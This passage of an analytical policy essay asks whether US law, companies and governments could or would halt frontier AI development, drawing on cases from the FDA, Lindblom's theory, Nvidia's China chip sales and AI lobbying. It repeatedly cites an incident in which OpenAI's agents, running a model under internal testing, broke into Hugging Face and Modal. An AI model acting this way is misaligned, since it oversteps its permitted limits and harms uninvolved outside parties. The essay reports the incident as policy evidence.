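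In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much power they had. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, though loyalty to Altman mattered too. The board had no legal duty to maximise investors' returns, but it could not keep Altman out, and he was back within five days.

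People often claim that the law requires directors to maximise profit, and some court rulings support this. In 1919, Michigan's supreme court ordered Ford to pay a special dividend after Henry Ford said he wanted to spend the company's money on cheaper cars and more jobs. In 2010, a Delaware court ruled that Craigslist's directors could not justify a measure against eBay, a minority shareholder, by saying they did not want to maximise the company's value.

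But in ordinary decisions, the business judgment rule gives directors a lot of freedom. Courts presume that informed, honest directors with no conflicts of interest are acting for the good of the company, and do not replace the directors' judgement with their own. The Michigan court refused to interfere with Ford's plans to expand his factories. In 1968, an Illinois court dismissed a shareholder's suit against the Chicago Cubs baseball club over its president's refusal to install floodlights for night games, partly because he thought they would harm the neighbourhood. CVS, an American pharmacy chain, gave up about $2 billion a year in sales when it stopped selling tobacco in 2014. An AI company's directors could similarly defend a pause by pointing to lawsuits, lost trust or the cost of another break-in. Their defence would be weaker if they said that shareholders' interests did not matter,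 or if they were selling the company, when Delaware courts generally expect directors to seek the best price.

Anthropic and OpenAI have even more freedom because both are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

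This legal form lets directors stop but does little to make them. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less and the company is listed. A member of the public harmed by a model cannot sue on this ground. OpenAI accepted a firmer rule when it restructured in October 2025, agreeing with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that a safety committee of its non-profit parent could halt the release of a model. That committee would still have to take account of the staff and investors who defeated the board in 2023.

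### China

A US law could bind every American developer, so OpenAI and Anthropic would not have to fear being overtaken by each other, but it could not bind developers in China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. The six-month gap that Scher and colleagues estimated leaves the United States little time to pause alone.

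Bessent's conclusion follows if China would continue regardless of what the United States did. If Chinese leaders also fear losing control of AI, the two countries may be in a stag hunt, and a verified agreement could work. Michael Thiessen, a Google engineer who signed "Pacing the Frontier", wrote that China had indicated a desire to cooperate on safety. A stated desire is weak evidence, but the United States could test it by negotiating. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks an agreement could begin with those two countries alone.

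The proposals rely on frontier AI needing huge numbers of chips from a small group of suppliers. Inspectors under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would need a way to tell training from inference. Research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thezvi points to, suggests one method. If an operator reports enough detail about a computation, someone else can repeat it and get exactly the same numbers, so inspectors could rerun samples and catch false reports. This would not reveal a hidden data centre, or a better algorithm that made a small one more powerful. Inspections would not have to be as reliable if a country could gain little by cheating before anyone noticed.

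The US government has shown little interest in finding out whether this could work. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down joint safety work despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. He announced the voluntary accord with six American companies at about the same time. Such an accord gives Washington no information about what Chinese laboratories are doing and does not reassure Beijing about American ones. Until that changes, both countries have reason to continue even if they would prefer to stop together. Reducing the companies' political influence would not solve this problem, although it might make a president more willing to negotiate.

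### Did the companies create the race they complain about?

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied to the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier": "It is their company. They could just stop." The companies helped create the race. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google, and its launch of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed Google to rush out its own products. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, promising to be more careful, and it became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

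This history is a good reason to distrust the companies' promises, but if OpenAI closed tomorrow, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers would still continue. Some people think a company should stop anyway. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, left in September because he did not want to contribute to a race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. His argument is strongest if building the technology is wrong whatever others do, and weaker if the aim is to reduce the total risk, since a careless company may take the place of a careful one that leaves.

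Critics also suspect that the calls for a slowdown are a form of marketing. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai pointed out in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) that Anthropic made its call soon after filing for a stock market listing. Warning that a product may soon be too powerful to control is one way of telling investors that it is powerful. The timing is equally consistent with marketing and with sincere worry about rapid progress.

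A better test of this view is how companies respond to rules that would also bind their rivals. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. If a state required audits of every large developer, OpenAI would not fall behind Anthropic or Google, so fear of losing to a domestic rival cannot explain opposition to such a rule. The cost of audits or a dislike of differing state laws might. OpenAI says it is developing safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

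Competition explains even less of Meta's position. In August, Zuckerberg wrote that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership, which is partly an argument about China. But he also told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he worried more about centralised control of AI than about any of the specific risks others were discussing, and that the safeguard was to put the technology in everybody's hands. Someone who believes that could oppose a halt even if every company agreed to it.

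## The view that resisting a ban is often justified

In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, because it had caused bladder tumours in rats. The diet-food industry campaigned against the ban, dieters and diabetics complained to Congress, and Congress suspended the ban before the end of the year. The companies were protecting their sales, but they were also right about saccharin. Scientists later found that the tumours came from a process in rats that does not occur in people, and in 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens.

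### Why officials may ban too much

People injured by a drug the FDA approved can testify before Congress, but hardly anyone connects a death with the agency's decision to hold back a drug that would have prevented it. David Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) recounts that Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, could not find a single congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals had been too frequent to count. An official who blocked an AI model that would have helped to find a treatment would be similarly safe from blame.

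Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the losses this caution causes. He studied a law that Congress passed in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe. The law also required them to prove to the FDA that the drug worked, and it removed the agency's deadline for deciding.

The number of new drugs fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To test whether the law was responsible, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to build an equation that predicted the number from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. Fifteen years of data are weak evidence for that, and thalidomide might have made companies more cautious even without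 a new law. But Britain went through the same disaster, and the United States still went from introducing 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 to only about half as many in 1966–71.

Losing these drugs would not matter if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if false claims had misled doctors before 1962, doctors would have stopped prescribing the useless drugs after a few years' experience. He compared the prices and market shares of new drugs one year and four years after launch, and found that demand had hardly fallen. He then estimated the consumer surplus from the missing drugs, which is the amount above the price that buyers would have been willing to pay.

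By his figures, the law cost consumers $300–400 million a year in lost surplus, and another $50 million because older drugs faced less competition. It saved them at most $100–150 million on ineffective drugs, and probably less than half that. The net effect was like a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on prescription drugs each year.

The FDA told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the agency's idea of importance was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant change. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, had a better objection than the FDA's to Peltzman's method, which relies on a drug's sales to show its worth. Nelson argued that sales do not show this because doctors often prescribe badly.

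Peltzman had checked his results against reviews by the American Medical Association, which gave him grounds to question 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but the law may have improved the quality of new drugs more than he allowed. Seidman reports that an economist on a government review panel later decided that the evidence did not permit a firm judgement on the law's overall effect. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau admitted that some drugs sold only abroad offered gains in safety or effectiveness.

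More recent evidence also suggests that delay can be harmful. *Peltzman Revisited*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, finds that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Those vaccines still went through large trials first, so this is a better argument for quick approval than for having no approval process.

### Who would influence an AI regulator

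Stigler expected an industry to capture its own regulator, but Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, worries at least as much about capture by other industries and professions. Ball, who wrote the paper as a fellow at several policy organisations before he joined OpenAI, accepts that regulators tend to defer to companies that know more than they do, but observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies have something to lose from AI, and a single powerful agency would give them one place to lobby against it. They could ask, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work.

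Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. His argument therefore counts against giving an agency wide discretion to halt AI, but much less against a ban that Congress itself passes.

Groups that want regulation to protect them from competition seldom say so, and may instead rely on allies who have a moral case. The economist Bruce Yandle named these alliances in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers supported the same bans because legal sellers were their competitors, as Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*. The bootleggers' interest alone might not have been enough to pass a ban, but the Baptists supplied a moral case. Yandle, who had worked as a government economist, concluded that industry and labour want regulators to protect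 them from competition and technological change (quoted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, 2025).

A halt to AI could attract a similar alliance, with people who fear for human survival on the same side as law firms that fear cheap legal advice. AI companies could be bootleggers too. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, existing models would stay in use but nobody could train a much better one, so today's leading companies would have less to fear from newcomers. This is a good reason to ask who would gain from a halt, but it does not show that the halt is a mistake, since a ban on a poisonous food additive saves lives even though it also benefits the makers of substitutes.

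Ball's alternative is for a government commission to license several competing private regulators, which developers could choose whether to join. Each regulator would set safety and security standards and audit its members once a year. In return, members could not be sued for harm caused by customers misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a regulator ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and all its members would lose their protection. Ball hopes this would stop developers from flocking to the most lenient regulator.

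Competition might produce better tests than a single agency would. But nobody in this system could halt a model. A developer that failed an audit would lose its protection from lawsuits but could keep selling. A developer that expected to fail would not have to join.

### The appeal against banning open-weight models

In July 2026, companies used several of these arguments against a possible ban on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many of the most popular ones are Chinese, and some officials in the Trump administration wanted to limit their use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies published a letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". Willison counted 235 signatories by early August.

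The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on Microsoft's website, argues for open models on economic and safety grounds. According to the letter, start-ups and universities can build on open models without paying to train their own, and customers do not have to depend on one supplier. On safety, it argues that defenders need equally capable models because attackers already use advanced AI. It adds that outsiders can inspect open models for flaws, whereas closed models can fail in ways that only the developer sees.

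Hugging Face and Modal, which OpenAI's agents broke into, both signed the letter. The break-in supports the letter's claim that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe, since the agents ran on a model that OpenAI was testing internally. But if that model had been open, anyone could have run it, and Ball notes that people with a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

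Many signatories would profit from what they recommend. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models, and Hugging Face hosts open models. OpenAI's and Google's support is harder to explain, because they sell mostly closed models and a ban would hurt their competitors. Both signed within days, while Anthropic had not signed, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). They risked little by signing, and they may have feared that the government would ban other models next. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Fortune that a ban would set an awful precedent.

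The signatories concede that a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Yet they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when the maker can recall the product, but copies of an open model will already be circulating by then. The inability to recall copies also weakens the case for banning models that are already public, because criminals would keep theirs even if law-abiding companies complied.

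### Different rules in every state

Companies also object that each American state may write its own AI law. Suppose 20 states adopt different audit rules, and complying with each state's rules costs a company $1 million a year, whatever its size. The total of $20 million is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half for one that takes in $40 million.

Drug regulation may have had this effect. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that stricter rules had raised the cost and risk of developing drugs, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. Legislators can exempt small AI developers by regulating only the most capable models. But as Ball points out, today's most advanced capabilities soon become ordinary, so a fixed threshold will eventually cover companies that can't afford to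 comply.

Legislators could raise the threshold as costs fall, and a single national law would remove the duplication. This argument therefore supports uniform rules, and a company that opposes a national law as well as state ones must have some other reason. The argument also has little to do with a halt, which would take away a company's product but involve much less paperwork than 20 kinds of audit.

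### The right to contest an order

When the government orders a company to stop a product, the company has the same right as anyone else to ask officials for their legal authority and their evidence. This matters most when the authority is doubtful, as critics said it was when the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic's models. If companies could not object, a president could use the same power against a developer that had criticised him. Often only the company has both the information and the money to show that the government has made a mistake.

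A company has the right to object to a halt even if its product is unsafe, just as a guilty defendant has the right to a lawyer. The public can therefore infer very little from a lawsuit or lobbying campaign about whether the halt was justified. The right to object does not include hiding test results or ignoring an order while a court considers it. People the product might harm have the same right to be heard, but by Olson's reasoning each has much less incentive to pay for a campaign. How far US courts protect a company's models and political spending as speech is a separate legal question.

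### A position between a halt and inaction

Someone can oppose a halt without wanting governments to leave AI alone. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. In their view, AI executives who predict a century of progress within a few years overlook this limit, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI as the main way to keep people safe.

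They are equally critical of people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want to limit AI to protect them. They give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. They would also look for ways to speed up clinical trials, which will become the bottleneck if AI makes drug discovery faster. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want governments to put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

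Kapoor and colleagues concede that slowing change can provide valuable time, so their view allows for a moratorium. If models improve faster than institutions do, a pause might let institutions catch up. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI is about to take over its own development, because agents have made rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers but not on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

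The argument about bottlenecks applies better to AI's benefits than to its dangers. A hospital must retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it can use a new system, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any organisation having to adopt them.

### When harm is permanent or falls on outsiders

Peltzman's argument depends on people learning from their mistakes. If a doctor prescribes a useless drug, notices that it doesn't work and stops, the patient has lost some money. But learning doesn't help when the first mistake is permanent or when the victim had no say. The FDA kept thalidomide off the market, but about 20,000 Americans received it as an experimental drug, and ten babies were born with deformities after their mothers took it early in pregnancy.

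Peltzman admitted that this analysis was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, but said that his other work on those drugs made the law look even worse. When Nelson challenged him to name a valuable drug that Americans were missing, he named two, including practolol, a British heart medicine. Its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it had damaged some patients' eyes.

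Hugging Face and Modal never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. In 2025, Ball anticipated a case much like theirs, writing that a developer should probably be liable if its model escaped from testing and began to defraud people. Damages can compensate a company for a break-in, but they can't compensate people killed in an accident.

Defenders of resistance reply that a halt can also do permanent harm. Patients can die waiting for a treatment delayed by a ban they did not choose. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Nelson's subcommittee that it was "choosing one set of deaths and suffering" against another. A temporary halt may also outlast its purpose, because officials who lift it will take the blame for anything that goes wrong.

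This reply is convincing when the two harms are of similar size. Suppose a one-year halt to AI would cause 100,000 deaths by delaying medical research. Counting only the present population of about eight billion, the halt would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. Defenders can answer that nobody can measure so small a risk, and that the same reasoning could justify banning almost any new technology. They can also argue that a halt in one country might not reduce the risk at all if developers elsewhere carried on.

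Companies that say the danger is large cannot give the first of those answers as easily. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the low end of the estimate from Anthropic's Hubinger, a halt would be worth 100,000 lives if it removed one part in 8,000 of that risk. A company that accepted his figure could still argue that a halt would not work, but could hardly argue that the lost benefits were too great.

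## The view that governments depend on the industry they would have to stop

Even an official who thought AI was dangerous and owed the companies nothing might refuse to order a halt, because governments want the investment, jobs and tax revenue that the industry brings, and their armed forces want its technology. If this need is the main obstacle to a halt, it would remain even if the companies stopped lobbying.

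### Lindblom's argument

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom made the general case in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, companies decide where to build factories, how many people to hire and which technologies to develop. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it usually can't order one to invest, so it has to make investment attractive, for instance with low taxes, subsidies or light rules. Voters blame the government when jobs disappear, so politicians who want to stay in office have to keep companies willing to invest. The blog Think in the Morning describes the result as an indirect veto over public policy. Lindblom called it the "privileged position" of business, because other interest groups have no comparable power over the economy. Mobil Oil published an advertisement disputing the book.

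This dependence can deter governments from regulating an industry even if no company lobbies. Suppose a government passes a strict rule for an industry that employs 500,000 people and plans to invest $100 billion over the next year. No company objects, but each cancels the projects that would no longer make money under the rule, and together they cut planned investment by a fifth. If employment falls in proportion, 100,000 people lose their jobs. Share prices also drop, which hurts people with pension funds. The governing party loses the next election. Its successor considers a similar rule for another industry, but drops the idea when its economists predict similar losses.

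No company in this story made a threat or coordinated with another. The free-riding that Olson described is no obstacle, because each company cancels projects to protect its own profits. A researcher looking for corporate influence on the second government would find no meetings, donations or defeated bill. This makes the theory hard to test, because the researcher would find the same thing if the government had never wanted the rule.

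The influence is easier to see when a company is choosing where to build. *Politics is no Match for Business* (hans-blokland.nl) applies Lindblom's idea to Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a German state with a Social Democratic government. Officials there let Tesla start building in 2020 under provisional permits, nearly two years before final approval.

Dependence and capture can lead to the same decision, but they need different remedies. An official who protects investment may be doing what most voters want, which would not count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. Stricter rules on gifts, or on officials taking jobs in the industry, would reduce capture but leave the government just as worried about job losses. The government would need another source of growth or another supplier to become less dependent. Lindblom also thought a government could buy companies' cooperation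 by guaranteeing their profits, much as defence contractors accept close control in return for assured income.

Building data centres already contributes to American growth, which gives governments plenty of reason to worry about halting AI. Companies are funding much of this construction because they expect better models, so they could cancel data centres as soon as Congress looked likely to halt training.

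### Rivalry with China as a reason not to regulate

Governments also depend on AI companies for their defence. An official may accept that a technology is dangerous and still think it would be worse for a rival to have it first. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) traces how this worry became an argument against safety rules in general.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race and can deal with the risks afterward. The belief has spread since 2022. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, said when announcing a 2025 Senate hearing on the AI race that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style regulations. Democrats were more willing to say well-designed rules could help, but they also wanted to stay ahead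 of China.

China also partly relaxed its planned rules for generative AI. The draft would have required companies to obtain licences in advance. The final version, issued in July 2023, dropped the blanket licensing but kept strict content controls and mandatory security assessments. Abiri concedes that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because officials there deliberate in private.

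American companies made this argument in March 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its planned AI strategy. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google called for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Amazon wrote that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" would serve national security best. Anthropic supported the aim of maintaining American dominance and warned that developers might have to move abroad if they could not get enough energy. Anthropic's warning openly describes Lindblom's mechanism, although it was about energy and not safety rules.

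Some of these submissions support Abiri's account more than others. OpenAI and Google asked for relief from specific laws, and OpenAI offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Anthropic used similar language about China but also asked the government to build up its ability to test powerful models. Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. His company's call in June 2026 for a way to pause globally is consistent with that, because a global pause would bind those adversaries too.

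According to Abiri, the case for sacrificing regulation assumes that a technological lead will last. But the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a lead of a few months gained by skipping safety work would soon be worth little. The case also assumes that rules slow companies down a lot. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Finally, the case assumes that racing makes a country safer. Abiri expects unregulated AI to help hostile propagandists and hackers first, then people trying to make biological weapons, and eventually to produce systems that nobody can control.

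All this supports regulation more than a halt. Bessent could cite the same short leads as a reason not to pause alone, and evidence that good rules cost companies little is irrelevant if the aim is to stop those companies. Abiri's last argument applies more directly to a halt, because a country's own AI can harm it whether or not a rival has something similar, as when agents from OpenAI, an American company, broke into Hugging Face and Modal.

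### Nvidia's chip sales to China

Most AI companies can present their success as a gain for national security. That was harder for Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier AI, because it wanted to sell to China, a US rival. The US government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022 to limit what Chinese developers and the Chinese military can do with AI.

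The restrictions began to loosen in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. It had also blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. It let those sales resume that summer, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. China provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024.

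Huang then pressed for permission to sell the more powerful H200. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that he had lobbied the White House for months and had become close to Trump. He argued publicly that a ban would force Chinese companies to develop better chips, while sales would keep them dependent on American technology (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). He had also told investors that a $50 billion market was "effectively closed" to American companies.

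On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to "approved customers" in China. In return the government would take a 25% surcharge, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). A month later the Commerce Department switched from presuming it would refuse licences for these sales to reviewing applications case by case.

The public learned on 19 November 2026 how the department had used this discretion, from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the department had approved about 880,000, or 26%. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the search company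 Baidu could buy 43,000 and BYD 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. The department has a partial defence, because it approved some buyers' licences before they were added to the list, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

None of these chips had shipped to China by May 2026, and in July a Commerce official told Congress that there had been "very few" deliveries. Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. So Nvidia won a large concession but made far fewer sales than it allowed.

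It is unclear how much of that concession came from dependence. Huang lobbied hard, and the surcharge gave the government a financial reason to agree. Trump also wanted good relations with China. In ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), he suggests that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed other chip restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Those restrictions concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that US officials suspected of diverting chips to China.

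Megaspeed was also at the centre of the scandal that weakened Nvidia's position. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after admitting to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Four days later the Commerce Department filed a rule targeting a loophole that had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre they know will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for customers headquartered in the United States.

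The department's own announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Inland News Today's *Commerce closes China’s backdoor to Nvidia chips after White House steps in* (2026) took this as a sign that both had bypassed Lutnick. The licensing records cannot have prompted the rule, because the committee released them three days after the department filed it.

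Nvidia then announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, although it still had licences to do so. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told Huang that he didn't care "how indispensable you or others think you are" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put profit ahead of national security. Two House committees had also questioned Huang in private that week. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that, by the committees' count, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times.

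Nvidia's defeat was only partial. The new rule restricts rentals and sales through other countries, but it doesn't revoke the policy of allowing H200 sales to China, and Nvidia could resume shipments. The rule also formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting model weights. Still, within weeks of the first reports about Huang and Megaspeed, the government tightened its controls on a company it needed. Nvidia had done best while few voters were paying attention to export licences, as Olson's theory would predict. Voters began paying attention only after a spy scandal, and a warning about AI safety would rarely attract as much.

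### Why Trump wanted Huang back

The government's dependence on Nvidia became clearer after Huang resigned. Lau and colleagues report that the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days that followed. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to change their minds, and they reinstated him on 23 November.

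Madhani and Rugaber (2026), in *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*, explain that the president had staked the country's growth on AI, and that he feared Huang's departure was dragging down the stock market and a Chinese company might hire Huang. Asked whether the falling share price had influenced him, Trump replied "Probably so", but said the long-term effect mattered more (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*). He directed the effort to reinstate Huang despite his security agencies' concerns about Huang's relationship, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026).

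This comes close to Lindblom's mechanism, because the board had not asked for the president's help and at first resisted it. But Trump also had personal reasons to act. Huang was a trusted adviser and a large donor to his White House ballroom project, and Trump's Nvidia holdings were worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025. Another president would also have worried about a trillion-dollar fall in the market, but might not have telephoned the directors.

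### Governments that acted against industries they needed

Governments have broken up, nationalised and banned industries that they depended on, so dependence cannot be the whole explanation. The Pentagon urged the Justice Department to drop its antitrust case against AT&T because the armed forces relied on the company's network, but in 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies to settle the case. Britain nationalised its coal mines in 1947, when coal supplied about nine-tenths of its energy. In February 1942 the United States government halted civilian car manufacturing, one of the country's largest industries. Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010 and closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023.

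Many political scientists therefore regard business as one interest group among several, with power that rises and falls with public opinion, the state of the economy and the strength of its opponents. The policy journal *The Public Interest* contrasts this view with the idea that business has a privileged position. Mitchell's *Conspicuous Corporation* starts from Lindblom's analysis but then examines the conditions in which business loses.

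Companies also depend on governments. Nvidia needs export licences, and AI developers need permits and electricity for their data centres. The Trump administration has intervened in companies from Intel to US Steel, which one expert calls "chaotic state capitalism" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang*). If a president can persuade a board to reinstate its chief executive, he might also persuade it to stop selling a product.

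Lindblom's defenders can reply that a government rarely gives up what an industry provides, even when it attacks the industry's owners. AT&T's customers could still make calls after the break-up, and British miners still dug coal. The cases of civilian cars and German reactors are closer to a halt on AI, because production did end. But American carmakers received military contracts that kept their factories busy, much as Lindblom suggested when he wrote about guaranteeing profits. Germany had other sources of electricity and took more than a decade to close its reactors.

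This reply implies that a government can stop one AI company more easily than the whole industry. When the Trump administration ended public access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June, customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. A government would have much more trouble replacing Nvidia's chips, or the investment it would lose if every developer had to stop training. To limit that loss, it could copy the policy of 1942 and pay the companies for other work, such as running existing models for public services or making software more secure.

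Prohibition is harder for Lindblom's defenders to explain. Taxes on alcohol provided nearly a third of federal revenue around 1910, yet in 1920 the United States banned the trade nationwide and paid brewers and distillers no compensation. But the government had already found a substitute in the permanent income tax, which Congress introduced in 1913 and which within a few years raised far more than alcohol ever had. When income tax revenue fell by more than half during the Depression, campaigners for repeal promised that taxes on beer and spirits would help replace the lost revenue, and Prohibition ended in 1933.

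## Does money decide what governments do?

Critics who believe that the AI industry has captured its regulators expect companies that outspend their opponents to usually get the laws they want, and politicians who oppose those companies to tend to lose their seats. Sceptics expect money to buy meetings but change few decisions, because they think parties, public opinion and existing law matter more. A decision that favours the industry does not prove the critics right, since the government may simply want the investment. A better test is whether the side that spends more wins more often.

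### Lobbying in Washington

*Generative Influence*, a Public Citizen report (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. It found that 3,570 people lobbied on at least one of these subjects in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022. Because many lobbyists work for several clients, the report also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. In 82% of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, the client was a company or a corporate trade group. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

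Spending kept rising in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September, nearly 60% more than in the same months of 2025, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

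These figures are only a rough measure of lobbying effort. A lobbyist who mentioned AI in one disclosure and spent the rest of the year on taxes still counts towards the 3,570. The clients include hospitals, banks and film companies, some of which may want AI restricted, as Ball warned when writing about professions that AI threatens. The spending totals cover everything a company lobbied on, including, for Nvidia, permission to export chips.

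We also can't infer influence from the totals. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI, but Congress did not regulate AI between 2020 and 2022 either, when little more than a third as many people were lobbying on it. The prospect of regulation may also be causing the surge, since companies hire lobbyists when legislators threaten to act. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress.

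### Super PACs and a seat in Manhattan

Elections allow a better test, because they have winners and losers. A *super PAC* is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two networks of super PACs dominated AI-related election spending in 2026.

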